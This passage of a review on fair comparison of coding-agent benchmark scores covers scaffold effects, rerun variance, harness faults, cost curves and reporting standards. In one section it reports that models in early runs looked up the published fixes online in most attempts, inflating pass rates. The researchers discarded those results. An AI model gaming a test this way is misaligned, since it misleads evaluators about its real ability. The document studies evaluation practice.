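A paired test uses only the tasks on which two runs disagree. On the larger set, all three agents completed 391 tasks with Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Code solved 11 that mini-SWE-agent failed, and mini-SWE-agent solved three that Claude Code failed. If the agents were equally good, each of these 14 tasks would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3, in either direction, is

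p = 2 × [C(14, 0) + C(14, 1) + C(14, 2) + C(14, 3)] / 2^14 = 5.7%

With three pairs of agents to compare, at least one small p-value is more likely to occur by chance. Correcting for this raises the p-value to 17%, so Claude Code's two-point lead is weak evidence that it is better.

Pairing removes the variation that comes from some tasks being easier than others. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.0 point with pairing, compared with about 1.7 points if the scores were treated as coming from separate sets of 391 tasks.

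With 45 tasks, even a paired test has low statistical power. Liu and Han assume that two runs disagree on 14% of tasks, or about six. Five disagreements that all favour one agent give p = 6.3%, which misses the usual 5% threshold, while six give p = 3.1%. The test can therefore reach significance only if at least six tasks differ, which has a 62% chance of happening. It would detect a real difference of 13 points about half the time. A much larger effect would change more than 14% of outcomes and would be easy to detect. With 445 tasks, the test would detect a difference of about five points 80% of the time.

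The larger set gave these pass rates, with reruns after the comma:

| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7% | 66.6% | 71.5%, 70.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2% | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7%, 84.0% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 95.1% | 93.4% | 93.1% |

Comparing three pairs of agents on each of four models gives 12 score differences. For eight of them, the whole 90% confidence interval lies within five points of zero. Liu and Han narrowed this margin from ten points to five after these runs, but five points matches what the task set can detect. The other four differences all involve OpenCode and a Qwen model. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

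A single run can be misleading, as it was for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In the first run, its three scores were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which was significant even after correction. Over both runs, the lead was 1.8 points and not significant.

Other studies find chance variation of a similar size. Liu and Han cite *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), in which scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across ten reruns of an unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) ran ten models eight times each on 280 chains of 20 consecutive programming requests. GLM-5.3 completed 46.4% of the chains on its first attempt but averaged 51.2% across all eight attempts.

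### Where the agent made a difference

The clearest effect in Liu and Han's data is that Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower with OpenCode on the larger set. In 34 runs, the model's last reply reached OpenCode's length limit, and 33 of those runs failed. Replies reached Claude Code's limit in 52 runs, but Claude Code prompted the model to continue, and only one run ended there. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit on the affected tasks, 99 of 146 attempts succeeded instead of 86 (p = 7.6%). The limit probably explains part of the deficit.

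With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard set, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. This lead is the largest of 21 comparisons on that set, so it probably overstates the true effect. On the larger set, the two agents were less than two points apart. Even so, OpenCode's results varied more from model to model than chance would predict.

The effect of a model's settings can depend on the agent. Turning off reasoning before each reply lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on the hard set by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but slightly raised it in the other two agents. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of the hard tasks in unmodified Claude Code, and 34 to 37 when Liu and Han removed the editing tools, removed the command line or used a year-old version of Claude Code.

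Agents differed more in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard set, Claude Code cost 3.2 times as much per task as OpenCode in the first run and 4.0 times as much in the second, without a detectable gain in tasks solved. In the first run, Claude Code made 88 calls per task with about 75,000 input tokens each, while OpenCode made 55 calls with 35,000 each. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive agent cost only 8% more than the cheapest. Short instructions don't guarantee a low cost, since mini-SWE-agent's are short, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it made 141 calls, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens of the three agents.

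### Other swaps of whole agents

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three agents on 50 command-line tasks, with one attempt per task. Depending on the agent, Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% to 50% of the tasks and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% to 46%. Differences of up to eight points on 50 tasks are weak evidence of whether the choice of agent affects the solve rate. The main finding was that one agent, OpenCode, used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, Goose.

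That ratio is probably much too high. Goose's total with Qwen is about 13,500 tokens per task, or 750 for each of its 18 turns. An agent that resends its instructions and history every turn would need far more. In Liu and Han's tests with GLM-5.3-Flash, even mini-SWE-agent averaged 46,000 input tokens per call. Goose's count may therefore leave out most of the text it resent. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust, but they list differences in how tokens are counted as a possible contributor.

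*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes a similar error in an earlier version of the same study. Some agents include cached text in the input tokens they report and others leave it out, and the software that combined these figures counted one agent's cached text twice. Correcting the error lowered the cost ratio between two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 from 2.6 to between 1.3 and 1.6. Some usage was never recorded, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3.

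*SWE-Bench Pro V2* ran three open-weight models on all 642 of its tasks in each of three coding agents: mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi. GLM-5.3's scores differed by 0.9 points between agents, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and Inkling's by 7.5. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in Pi.

The *SWE-Bench Pro V2* paper also divides up the variance in whether a run solved a task. The task explains 31.7%, the model 2.7%, the scaffold 0.3% and the combination of model and scaffold 0.4%. The remaining 65% is variation between runs on the same task. Because variance is measured in squared units, the model's share is nine times the scaffold's, but its effect on the pass rate is only about three times as large. With an average pass rate of 94%, these shares correspond to models typically scoring 3.9 points above or below average and scaffolds 1.3 points.

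The agent seems to matter more in *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which has 72 tasks that call for new rules in video games. Of these, 21 involve one game mechanic, 28 involve several, and 23 require changes to an existing game project. The table gives pass rates in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and OpenCode, in that order.

| Model | One mechanic | Several mechanics | Existing project | All tasks |
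|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 62 / 57 / 52% | 50 / 21 / 25% | 22 / 4 / 13% | 44 / 26 / 29% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 57 / 48 / 43% | 36 / 32 / 36% | 35 / 26 / 26% | 42 / 35 / 35% |
| Kimi-K3 | 52 / 52 / 33% | 43 / 21 / 18% | 13 / 9 / 17% | 36 / 26 / 22% |

Claude Code did best overall with all four models that ran in more than one agent. If the agents were equally good, the chance of this would be about 2%. Claude Code may have done better because it kept working for longer. Qwen-3.8-Max took 58 turns per task in Claude Code and 14 in Codex, although the agents may count turns differently. The gaps between agents don't grow steadily with the scope of the task. Each model had only one run per agent, and in the existing-project group one task is worth more than four points.

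*Zero2Repo* (2026), in which agents build whole projects from a specification, found that running the same model in a second coding agent changed its score by up to three tasks. The benchmark has only 17 tasks and used one run of each, so a three-task difference could be due to chance.

### A reversal between two kinds of task

Arjmandi compared agents from the model's own vendor with deepagents, an agent that works with models from many vendors. Each agent attempted 80 tasks twice. Of these tasks, 61 were changes to private codebases and 19 were contest problems published after the models' training. Overall, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48.8% in Anthropic's agent and 50.0% in deepagents.

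The near-tie combined two opposite results. Anthropic's agent trailed by 9.0 points on the codebase tasks, with a 95% interval from −17.2 to −0.8, and led by 23.7 points on the contest problems, with an interval from 2.6 to 44.7. Weighted by the number of tasks, the two gaps nearly cancel:

(61 × −9.0 + 19 × 23.7) / 80 ≈ −1.2

To test the reversal, Arjmandi shuffled the labels "codebase" and "contest" among the tasks. Only 0.3% of shuffles gave a gap between the groups as large as the observed one. But Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and other splits were possible. The result is still significant after correcting for four tests, but not after correcting for the seven tests in an earlier version of the analysis. With GPT-5.5, both agents solved every contest problem and differed by only 1.6 points on the codebase tasks.

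The sample also over-represented tasks on which the two vendors' agents disagreed. Arjmandi first ran both agents on 256 tasks and kept all 24 on which they disagreed, which made up 9% of the original set but 30% of the final one. The time limit may also have affected the results. With Claude Opus 4.8, deepagents reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs and Anthropic's agent in one. Arjmandi graded whatever code existed at that point, and 11 of the 32 runs passed. The reversal is not yet established, but it is worth testing in a new experiment.

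### The evidence for large scaffold effects

The strongest contrary evidence comes from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which records accuracy and cost for the same models in different scaffolds. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?*, analysed its results for 18 models on eight benchmarks. They started by predicting accuracy from price and benchmark:

log odds of success = a × log(price) + benchmark effect

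This explained about 52% of the variation. Adding an effect for each scaffold improved the prediction more than adding an effect for each model. Controlling for price makes sense for a buyer who wants the best score for a given budget. In some cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price.

Some of the gaps are far too large to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues report that moving from SWE-Agent to the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34%, GPT-5's from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's by nearly 48 points. Rankings also changed between scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues found that on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for AI assistants, two models kept the same order in two scaffolds only about 58% of the time.

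Scores on SWE-bench Verified's public leaderboard also vary by scaffold. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) finds a median gap of 15.6 points between each model's best and worst scores, among models submitted with at least two scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, ranged from 34% to 63% across nine scaffolds.

Liu and Han cite an even larger change reported in *Claw-SWE-bench* (2026), which compared five agents running the same model. One agent scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter connecting it to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full adapter. That 54-point gap is twice the 27-point spread among the five agents.

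### Faults in the connection

The adapter result shows that an agent's score can depend heavily on how well evaluators connect the agent to the benchmark. Smaller faults of this kind are common. OpenCode downloads its search program when it first needs it, which fails in a test without internet access. Liu and Han installed the program in advance, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 11 points lower on the hard set without it. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* runs, Pi and OpenCode used a different version of the software platform Node from the grader, which made grading crash in 13 runs.

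A rerun doesn't reveal such faults, because they recur every time and look like an effect of the agent. Other faults occur at random. In Arjmandi's study, a full disk caused 85 grading errors, and account problems, including exhausted credit with model providers, spoiled 71 runs. Arjmandi regraded or repeated the affected runs.

Internet access can distort results in the other direction. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts. Of the scored attempts that looked up the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. An agent with better web tools would have gained an advantage unrelated to programming. Liu and Han discarded these results and blocked internet access.

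A poor fit between scaffold and task could also explain many of the leaderboard gaps. The general-purpose scaffold makes the model take every action by writing Python code, while SWE-Agent has commands designed for editing software. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on this baseline. The agents in Liu and Han's study are all mature products for the same kind of work, so their scores should differ much less.

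### Different statistical questions

Controlling for price also hides part of the difference between models. Suppose one model costs $0.10 per task and scores 50% in every scaffold, while another costs $1 and scores 80%. Price then predicts the score perfectly, so adding the model's name to the regression explains nothing more, even though changing models raises the score by 30 points. The regression gives each model a single effect across all eight benchmarks, but most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so their effects are fitted to that benchmark. Both features make scaffolds seem to explain more of the variation in scores relative to models.

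Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, asks instead how much of the difference in ability between complete systems comes from each part. The analysis treats the odds of solving a task as depending on four things:

log odds of success = model + scaffold + pair − task difficulty

Across 166 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the model accounts for 53% of the variance in ability and the scaffold for 38%. The remaining 9% reflects how well a particular model and scaffold work together.

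The 38% is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. If a company submits its own model only in its own scaffold, a high score could be due to the model or the scaffold. Bulut repeated the analysis on 35 submissions in which every model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold had at least two models. The scaffold's share fell to 14% and the model's rose to 81%, but with so few submissions, the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models and scaffolds overlap more and submissions are meant to include five attempts per task, the model accounted for 88%, the scaffold for 8% and the particular combination of the two for 4%.

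These results agree with *SWE-Bench Pro V2* better than they seem to. That paper's shares include variation between tasks and between runs, which Bulut's leave out. Without those two parts, the paper's shares become 80% for the model, 9% for the scaffold and 11% for the pair.

The share of variance attributed to the scaffold also depends on which results a study includes. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recalculated the shares repeatedly, leaving out one combination of benchmark and scaffold each time. The shares for task difficulty and benchmark barely changed, but the scaffold's share was among those that changed most in relative terms. Bulut found that including just two broken result files would have raised the pair variance more than fivefold. *Pairing Matters* (2026) avoids missing combinations of model and agent by running every model in every agent.

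Chance can explain many of the smaller gaps, but not gaps of 30 points. *Coding Agents Have Converged* reports that repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold to SWE-bench Verified differed by a median of 5.4 points, and by 23 points in one case. Some of this variation may come from new versions of a scaffold submitted under the same name.

Bulut's pair term remains significant on both benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a typical pair effect multiplies the odds of success by about 1.4, which would raise a 50% pass rate to 58%. Training can produce such effects. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one agent's records lost up to 29 points when moved to another agent. Yet commercial models don't seem to need their vendor's agent. Claude Opus 5.5 gained at most four points from Claude Code on the larger set and nothing on the hard set. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 hard tasks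 in DeepSeek's own agent, within the range of its results in the other three agents.

### Do stronger models depend less on the scaffold?

The gap between agents, in percentage points, seems to be smaller for stronger models. Inkling, the weakest of the three models in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, had the largest gap, and on Liu and Han's larger set Claude Opus 5.5 had a smaller gap than either Qwen model. Stronger models might recover more easily from a missing tool or a confusing message, but they also score close to 100%, which leaves little room for a gap. The last column of the table therefore divides the odds of success in the best agent by the odds in the worst.

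| Model | Worst agent | Best agent | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6% | 71.5% | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 79.3% | 9.2 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 95.1% | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Most of the pattern disappears when the scores are expressed as odds. By this measure, Kimi K3's score depended on the agent almost as much as Inkling's did, and Claude Opus 5.5's depended on it slightly more than the weakest Qwen model's did. These odds ratios come from single runs, so differences of a few tenths mean little.

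Starace (*Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, 2026) predicted before the experiment that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but the results were mixed. Among Anthropic's models, the gap between scaffolds on the harder questions grew with capability. Scaffolds with several cooperating agents helped both the smallest and the largest Anthropic model but not two leading models from other companies, so the benefit depended more on the model's family than on its capability.

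A better test would need tasks that the strongest models still often fail. GameLogicBench is hard enough, with a best score of 53%, but Che and colleagues ran the top-scoring model, Claude Opus 5, only in Claude Code.

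## What would make a comparison between models fair

A fair comparison between models has to hold something constant, and evaluators disagree about what. They can give every model the same scaffold, give every model the same budget, run each model in the scaffold that suits it best, or plot each model's pass rate against its cost. The same two models can rank differently under these standards because each standard measures something different.

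### The same scaffold for every model

If two models run in the same scaffold on the same tasks, and the scaffold favours neither, any difference in their scores larger than chance would produce must come from the models. Epoch AI recommends comparing models in a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent, and warns that customising a scaffold for each model risks tuning the scaffold to the benchmark.

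But a shared scaffold may suit one model better than another. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold doesn't retry failed actions or check the model's work. The improved one adds retries and shortens the history, and the full one also checks each step and can return to an earlier state. The table gives pass rates averaged over two runs.

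| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Each model leads in one scaffold, but the changes of leader could be due to chance. If a rerun changes 13% of outcomes, as on Liu and Han's hard tasks, the gap between two of these averages has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and eight of the nine gaps between models are three points or less. The gains of 8.5 to 13 points from the minimal to the full scaffold are too large to be chance, but they partly reflect how bare the minimal scaffold is. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also chose models that were close together on a public leaderboard, which makes the choice of model look less important.

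A shared scaffold can also put some models at a disadvantage by sending every model requests in the same format. Epoch AI notes that most providers support one common format, but OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its own newer one. MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own format and the common one on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

At the other extreme, a scaffold can handle so much of a task that all models tie. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found this in a benchmark where an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable source and cleans them. The scaffold retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring also contributed to the tie, because it checked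 the form of a submission but not its contents. When the models had to decide on these steps themselves and the scoring used the correct records, eight models' scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. Some of the weakest models' failures may have come from copying out the records rather than from bad decisions. In coding, a scaffold that tests and filters many programs similarly takes over checks that a strong model might make unaided.

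### The same budget for every model

Extra attempts and longer runs usually raise a score, so a model allowed more attempts or longer runs has an advantage unrelated to its ability. Equal budgets remove that advantage. McFadyen and colleagues recommend them for tracking progress between generations of models, provided the budgets cover a wide range.

Comparing models at a single small token budget can understate the advantage of newer models. On 12 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, raising the limit from the usual one million tokens to ten million increased scores by an average of 11.7 points. The two oldest of the six models levelled off sooner, while the newer ones generally kept improving.

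The token limit matters less for coding agents at the upper end of the usual range. Raising it from 7.3 million to ten million tokens on TerminalBench added only 1.3 points, and SWE-Bench Pro gained even less from a larger increase. But published evaluations of SWE-Bench Pro use limits equivalent to between about 473,000 and 16 million tokens, so two leaderboards can publish different scores for the same model even if each gives every model the same limit. It also matters whether the limit is set in tokens or money, since equal token budgets can cost very different amounts.

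### Each model in its best scaffold

Someone who needs the best possible result will choose a scaffold that suits the model over a neutral one, so a test in a poorly suited scaffold underestimates what that person could achieve. For this reason, Epoch AI recommends using leading products such as Claude Code to measure the limits of current AI.

However, nobody can be sure they have found a model's best scaffold, and evaluators rarely search equally hard for every model. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overstates the model's performance. If nine scaffolds were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2.5 points, the highest of the nine would be almost four points too high on average.

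What counts as best also depends on what the user wants. *ParetoSaddler* (2026) presents a method that automatically improves agent scaffolds for both quality and cost. It can search for a range of trade-offs between the two, or for the cheapest scaffold that keeps quality above a set level, and these searches may lead to different scaffolds. To check that improvements carry over to new tasks, the experiments don't use closely related tasks for both optimisation and evaluation. Without that separation, a scaffold's gains may come from fitting the benchmark.

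### A curve of pass rate against cost

A curve of pass rate against spending per problem shows how a model scores for a buyer who can spend $0.20 on each problem and for one who can spend $20. It also shows whether the pass rate was still rising at the largest budget tested, in which case the model could probably score higher with a larger one.

Full curves are expensive if every point needs its own run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a cost of about $46,000 for 242 agent runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or about $190 each. But one set of runs can supply many points. McFadyen and colleagues gave each run a large budget and recorded how many tokens it had used when it first submitted a correct answer. A run that succeeded after three million tokens counts as a failure at a limit of two million and as a success at four million.

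This shortcut assumes an agent with a small budget would work the same way as one with a large budget. It also counts any correct submission as a success, even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one. On SWE-Bench Pro the second problem was small, because models without feedback tended to keep a correct answer once they had found it.

A curve still describes a model in a particular scaffold. The curves of two models can also cross, in which case the better model depends on the budget.

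### Which standard answers which question

The most useful evidence for a model buyer is a curve of score against cost, measured with the scaffold they will use on tasks like their own. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that on scientific data analysis tasks, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. GPT-5 is the better purchase only if solving three more tasks in every hundred is worth the extra cost.

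Measuring how fast models improve requires testing each one with the same scaffold and the same range of budgets. Otherwise, improvements in scaffolds count as improvements in models. McFadyen and colleagues kept both constant across three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI. The scaffold must also leave enough of the task to the models. In its launch post for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says that earlier Claude models struggled with the game *Pokémon FireRed* even with extra tools, while Fable 5 finished it using only images of the screen. A test that always supplied the extra tools could miss part of that improvement.

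Governments that assess dangerous abilities want to know what a well-resourced user could achieve, so they need the score from the best available scaffold with a large budget. Even that score is a lower limit, since someone may find a better scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues add that results at small budgets matter for judging misuse by people with few resources.

### A ranking that reverses

Suppose model A costs $0.50 per attempt and model B costs $0.10. A user with $0.50 to spend on each problem can make one attempt with A or five with B. The figures below hold if attempts are independent, selection is free, and every problem in a band is equally hard for the model.

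| Model and method | Cost per problem | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one attempt | $0.50 | 95% | 70% | 30% |
| B, one attempt | $0.10 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| B, five attempts, perfect selector | $0.50 | 100% | 97% | 41% |
| B, five attempts, weaker selector on hard problems | $0.50 | 100% | 97% | 29% |

A leads in every band when both models make one attempt, and B leads in every band when both spend $0.50 and B has a perfect selector. In the last row, the selector picks a correct program for a hard problem only 70% of the time when one exists, so B's hard score falls from 41% to 29% (0.7 × 41%) and A leads in that band. If the bands are equally large, B still has the higher overall score, 75% to 65%.

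To match A on hard problems, B needs a selector that succeeds at least 73% of the time. Of the selectors described earlier, CodeT had a success rate of 18% on APPS competition problems, while symbolic equivalence partitioning averaged 92% on LiveCodeBench.

A's lead on hard problems also depends on the exact budget. In the next table, both models use the 70% selector whenever they make more than one attempt.

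| Budget per hard problem | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 0% | 10% |
| $0.50 | 30% | 29% |
| $0.60 | 30% | 33% |
| $1.00 | 36% | 46% |

A leads only from $0.50 to $0.59. Below that range the user can't afford an attempt with A, and above it B's extra attempts outweigh the selector's mistakes. An evaluator who tested only at $0.50 would conclude that A is better on hard problems, but a curve of score against budget would show that this holds only over a narrow range of budgets.

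Assuming that all the problems are equally difficult favours B. If B always solves the same 10% of the hard problems and never solves the rest, it still scores 10% after five attempts, and A leads by 20 points.

### What leaderboards and developers publish

Many public leaderboards mix scaffolds. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* collected data from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard when it had 101 agents built on 23 scaffolds. The leaderboard didn't record the cost of each run in enough detail to compare costs. Gorinova and colleagues list nine entries for Claude Opus 4.6, which range from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in ForgeCode. The benchmark's own scaffold, Terminus 2, scored 62.9%, so the model vendor's own agent did worse on these tasks than a neutral one. Some of the organisations that built these agents may have tuned them to the benchmark, so the gap between scaffolds may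 be smaller on new tasks.

Tables that combine several companies' figures have the same problem. A June table in R&D World (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 "with Codex CLI", beside Claude Fable 5 at 84.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 82.7%. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% as a single agent and 88.5% as a team of agents, but the table doesn't say which setup produced GPT-5.5's 84.4%. GPT-5.5 is therefore about level with Opus 4.8 or about four points behind, depending on which Opus 4.8 score the reader uses.

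The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* runs its models in shared scaffolds and plots accuracy against cost. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues built it with nine models and nine benchmarks, and found that earlier work had tested four or more of those models in the same scaffold on only two of the benchmarks. Even in a shared scaffold, the model itself can vary. They found that some providers replace the model behind a name without notice, and that services that pass requests to several providers may supply differently compressed versions of the same model.

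Developers' own scores have sometimes included repeated sampling. In 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* and its later announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave two kinds of score on SWE-bench Verified. For the higher scores, Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest.

| Model | Standard score | With parallel attempts and selection |
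|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% |

Sonnet 4 with parallel attempts scored three points higher than its successor with a single attempt. A reader who compared those two scores would conclude that the newer model was worse. The method didn't use the hidden tests to choose an answer, so the higher scores measure how often the selected answer was correct, rather than how often any of the attempts was. But Anthropic didn't state in either announcement how many attempts it made or what they cost, so a buyer can't tell whether the extra five to eight points were worth the money.

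Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* calls this presentation "arguably misleading" because users had no access to the version that earned the higher scores. The objection is strong for someone choosing a product but weaker for someone asking what the model can do at any price, since a company with enough money could build its own selector. Anthropic also published the standard scores.

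Those standard scores depended on the setup too. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic added an instruction to use tools "ideally more than 100 times", and it took OpenAI's results from OpenAI's own publications. In the Claude 4 comparison, OpenAI's scores covered 477 of the 500 tasks. That difference probably mattered little, because Epoch AI, which leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably, calculates that doing so would change GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points.

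For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic ran most tests at maximum reasoning effort, averaged five trials and again took competitors' figures from their own publications (Digital Applied, 2026). The model's documents disclose that in 20.9% of its Terminal-Bench trials, a safety filter triggered a switch to the older Claude Opus 4.8 partway through, so the score partly reflects another model's work. Anthropic expected such switches in fewer than 5% of sessions in ordinary use. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the switches kept several outside organisations from fully evaluating the model, and that every trial on one coding benchmark, ProgramBench, fell back to the older model.

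A correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 shows why reports should state the effort setting. On Vending-Bench, a simulated business, the model did best at "high" effort, not at "max" as the card had first stated. Choosing the best setting after seeing the results also raises the score slightly by chance.

Anthropic has started to plot some results against cost. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a SWE-Bench Pro chart from the June release. Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safety restrictions, leads at every price on that chart. Such a chart is far more useful to a buyer than a single percentage.

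A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task if it writes more, so a fair comparison can't rely on token prices alone. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The previous version cost $10 and $50, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). O'Shei's *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (2026) cites measurements by Artificial Analysis in which Fable 5.2 used almost four times as many tokens as the median model. It averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task across nine sets of tests, not all of them about coding.

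### Proposals for better reporting

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a "Harness Card" describing the scaffold. It would list the tools and limits, how the scaffold manages the history, when it retries, how it checks the model's work and which actions need permission. Gorinova and colleagues ask leaderboards to require submissions to state the versions of the model, scaffold, test environment and task set. They also want each submission to include at least one run in which something other than the model changes.

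Readers need more than a description of the scaffold to know how much of a score gap it caused. Suppose model C scores 60% in scaffold X and model D scores 64% in scaffold Y. If further runs give C 66% in Y and D 58% in X, then C is two points better in both scaffolds, and D appeared to lead only because it was tested in Y. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore recommend testing at least two models in at least two scaffolds, with the same tasks, limits and grading. This doubles the number of runs, and each combination must be run repeatedly to distinguish small gaps from chance.

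Disclosure also doesn't stop a developer from trying many scaffolds and publishing only the best result. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge this problem but worry that requiring one scaffold would discourage people from improving scaffolds. A reasonable compromise is to publish one score in a common scaffold and another in the developer's preferred one. Evaluators could reduce the risk that the common scaffold favors some models by using two with different designs and checking whether the ranking holds.

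Cost figures go out of date when prices change. In the example above, if the price of an attempt with A fell from $0.50 to $0.30, it would equal the price of three attempts with B. A would then solve 30% of the hard problems, while B would solve 27% even with a perfect selector. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* uses prices from a stated date, September 24, 2025, and makes them easy to update. Anyone can recalculate a run's cost at new prices if the evaluator publishes how many tokens of each kind the run used. Costs also vary between runs, so Kapoor and colleagues plotted the ranges of both total cost and accuracy in their 2024 comparison of coding agents.

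### The minimum report

To compare two coding scores, a reader needs the following for each.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version, provider, reasoning effort and any other model used | Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials |
| Scaffold version, tools, added instructions and limits on turns, tokens and time | Opus 4.6 scored between 58.0% and 79.8% in different agents |
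| Number of attempts, method of selection and any feedback from the hidden tests | Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% by the standard method and 80.2% with parallel attempts |
| Benchmark version, tasks left out and pass rate in each difficulty band | A total can hide opposite results on easy and hard problems |
| Number of complete runs and the variation between them | A gap of a few points may be chance |
| Tokens of each kind, cost at dated prices and time per task | Prices change, and a cheaper model may allow more attempts |
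| A score in a scaffold that both models have used | Without one, the gap may come from the scaffold |

If two evaluations differ only in the model, the reader can attribute a score gap too large to be chance to the model, at least in that scaffold. If the scaffolds or budgets also differ, the scores compare complete systems, and that comparison may still be what a buyer needs.

Most of this information takes little space to report. Anthropic's announcement of Sonnet 4.5 gives the tools, the added instruction, the number of tasks and the number of trials behind the 77.2% score. For the 82.0% score, one more sentence could have given the number of parallel attempts and their average cost per task.
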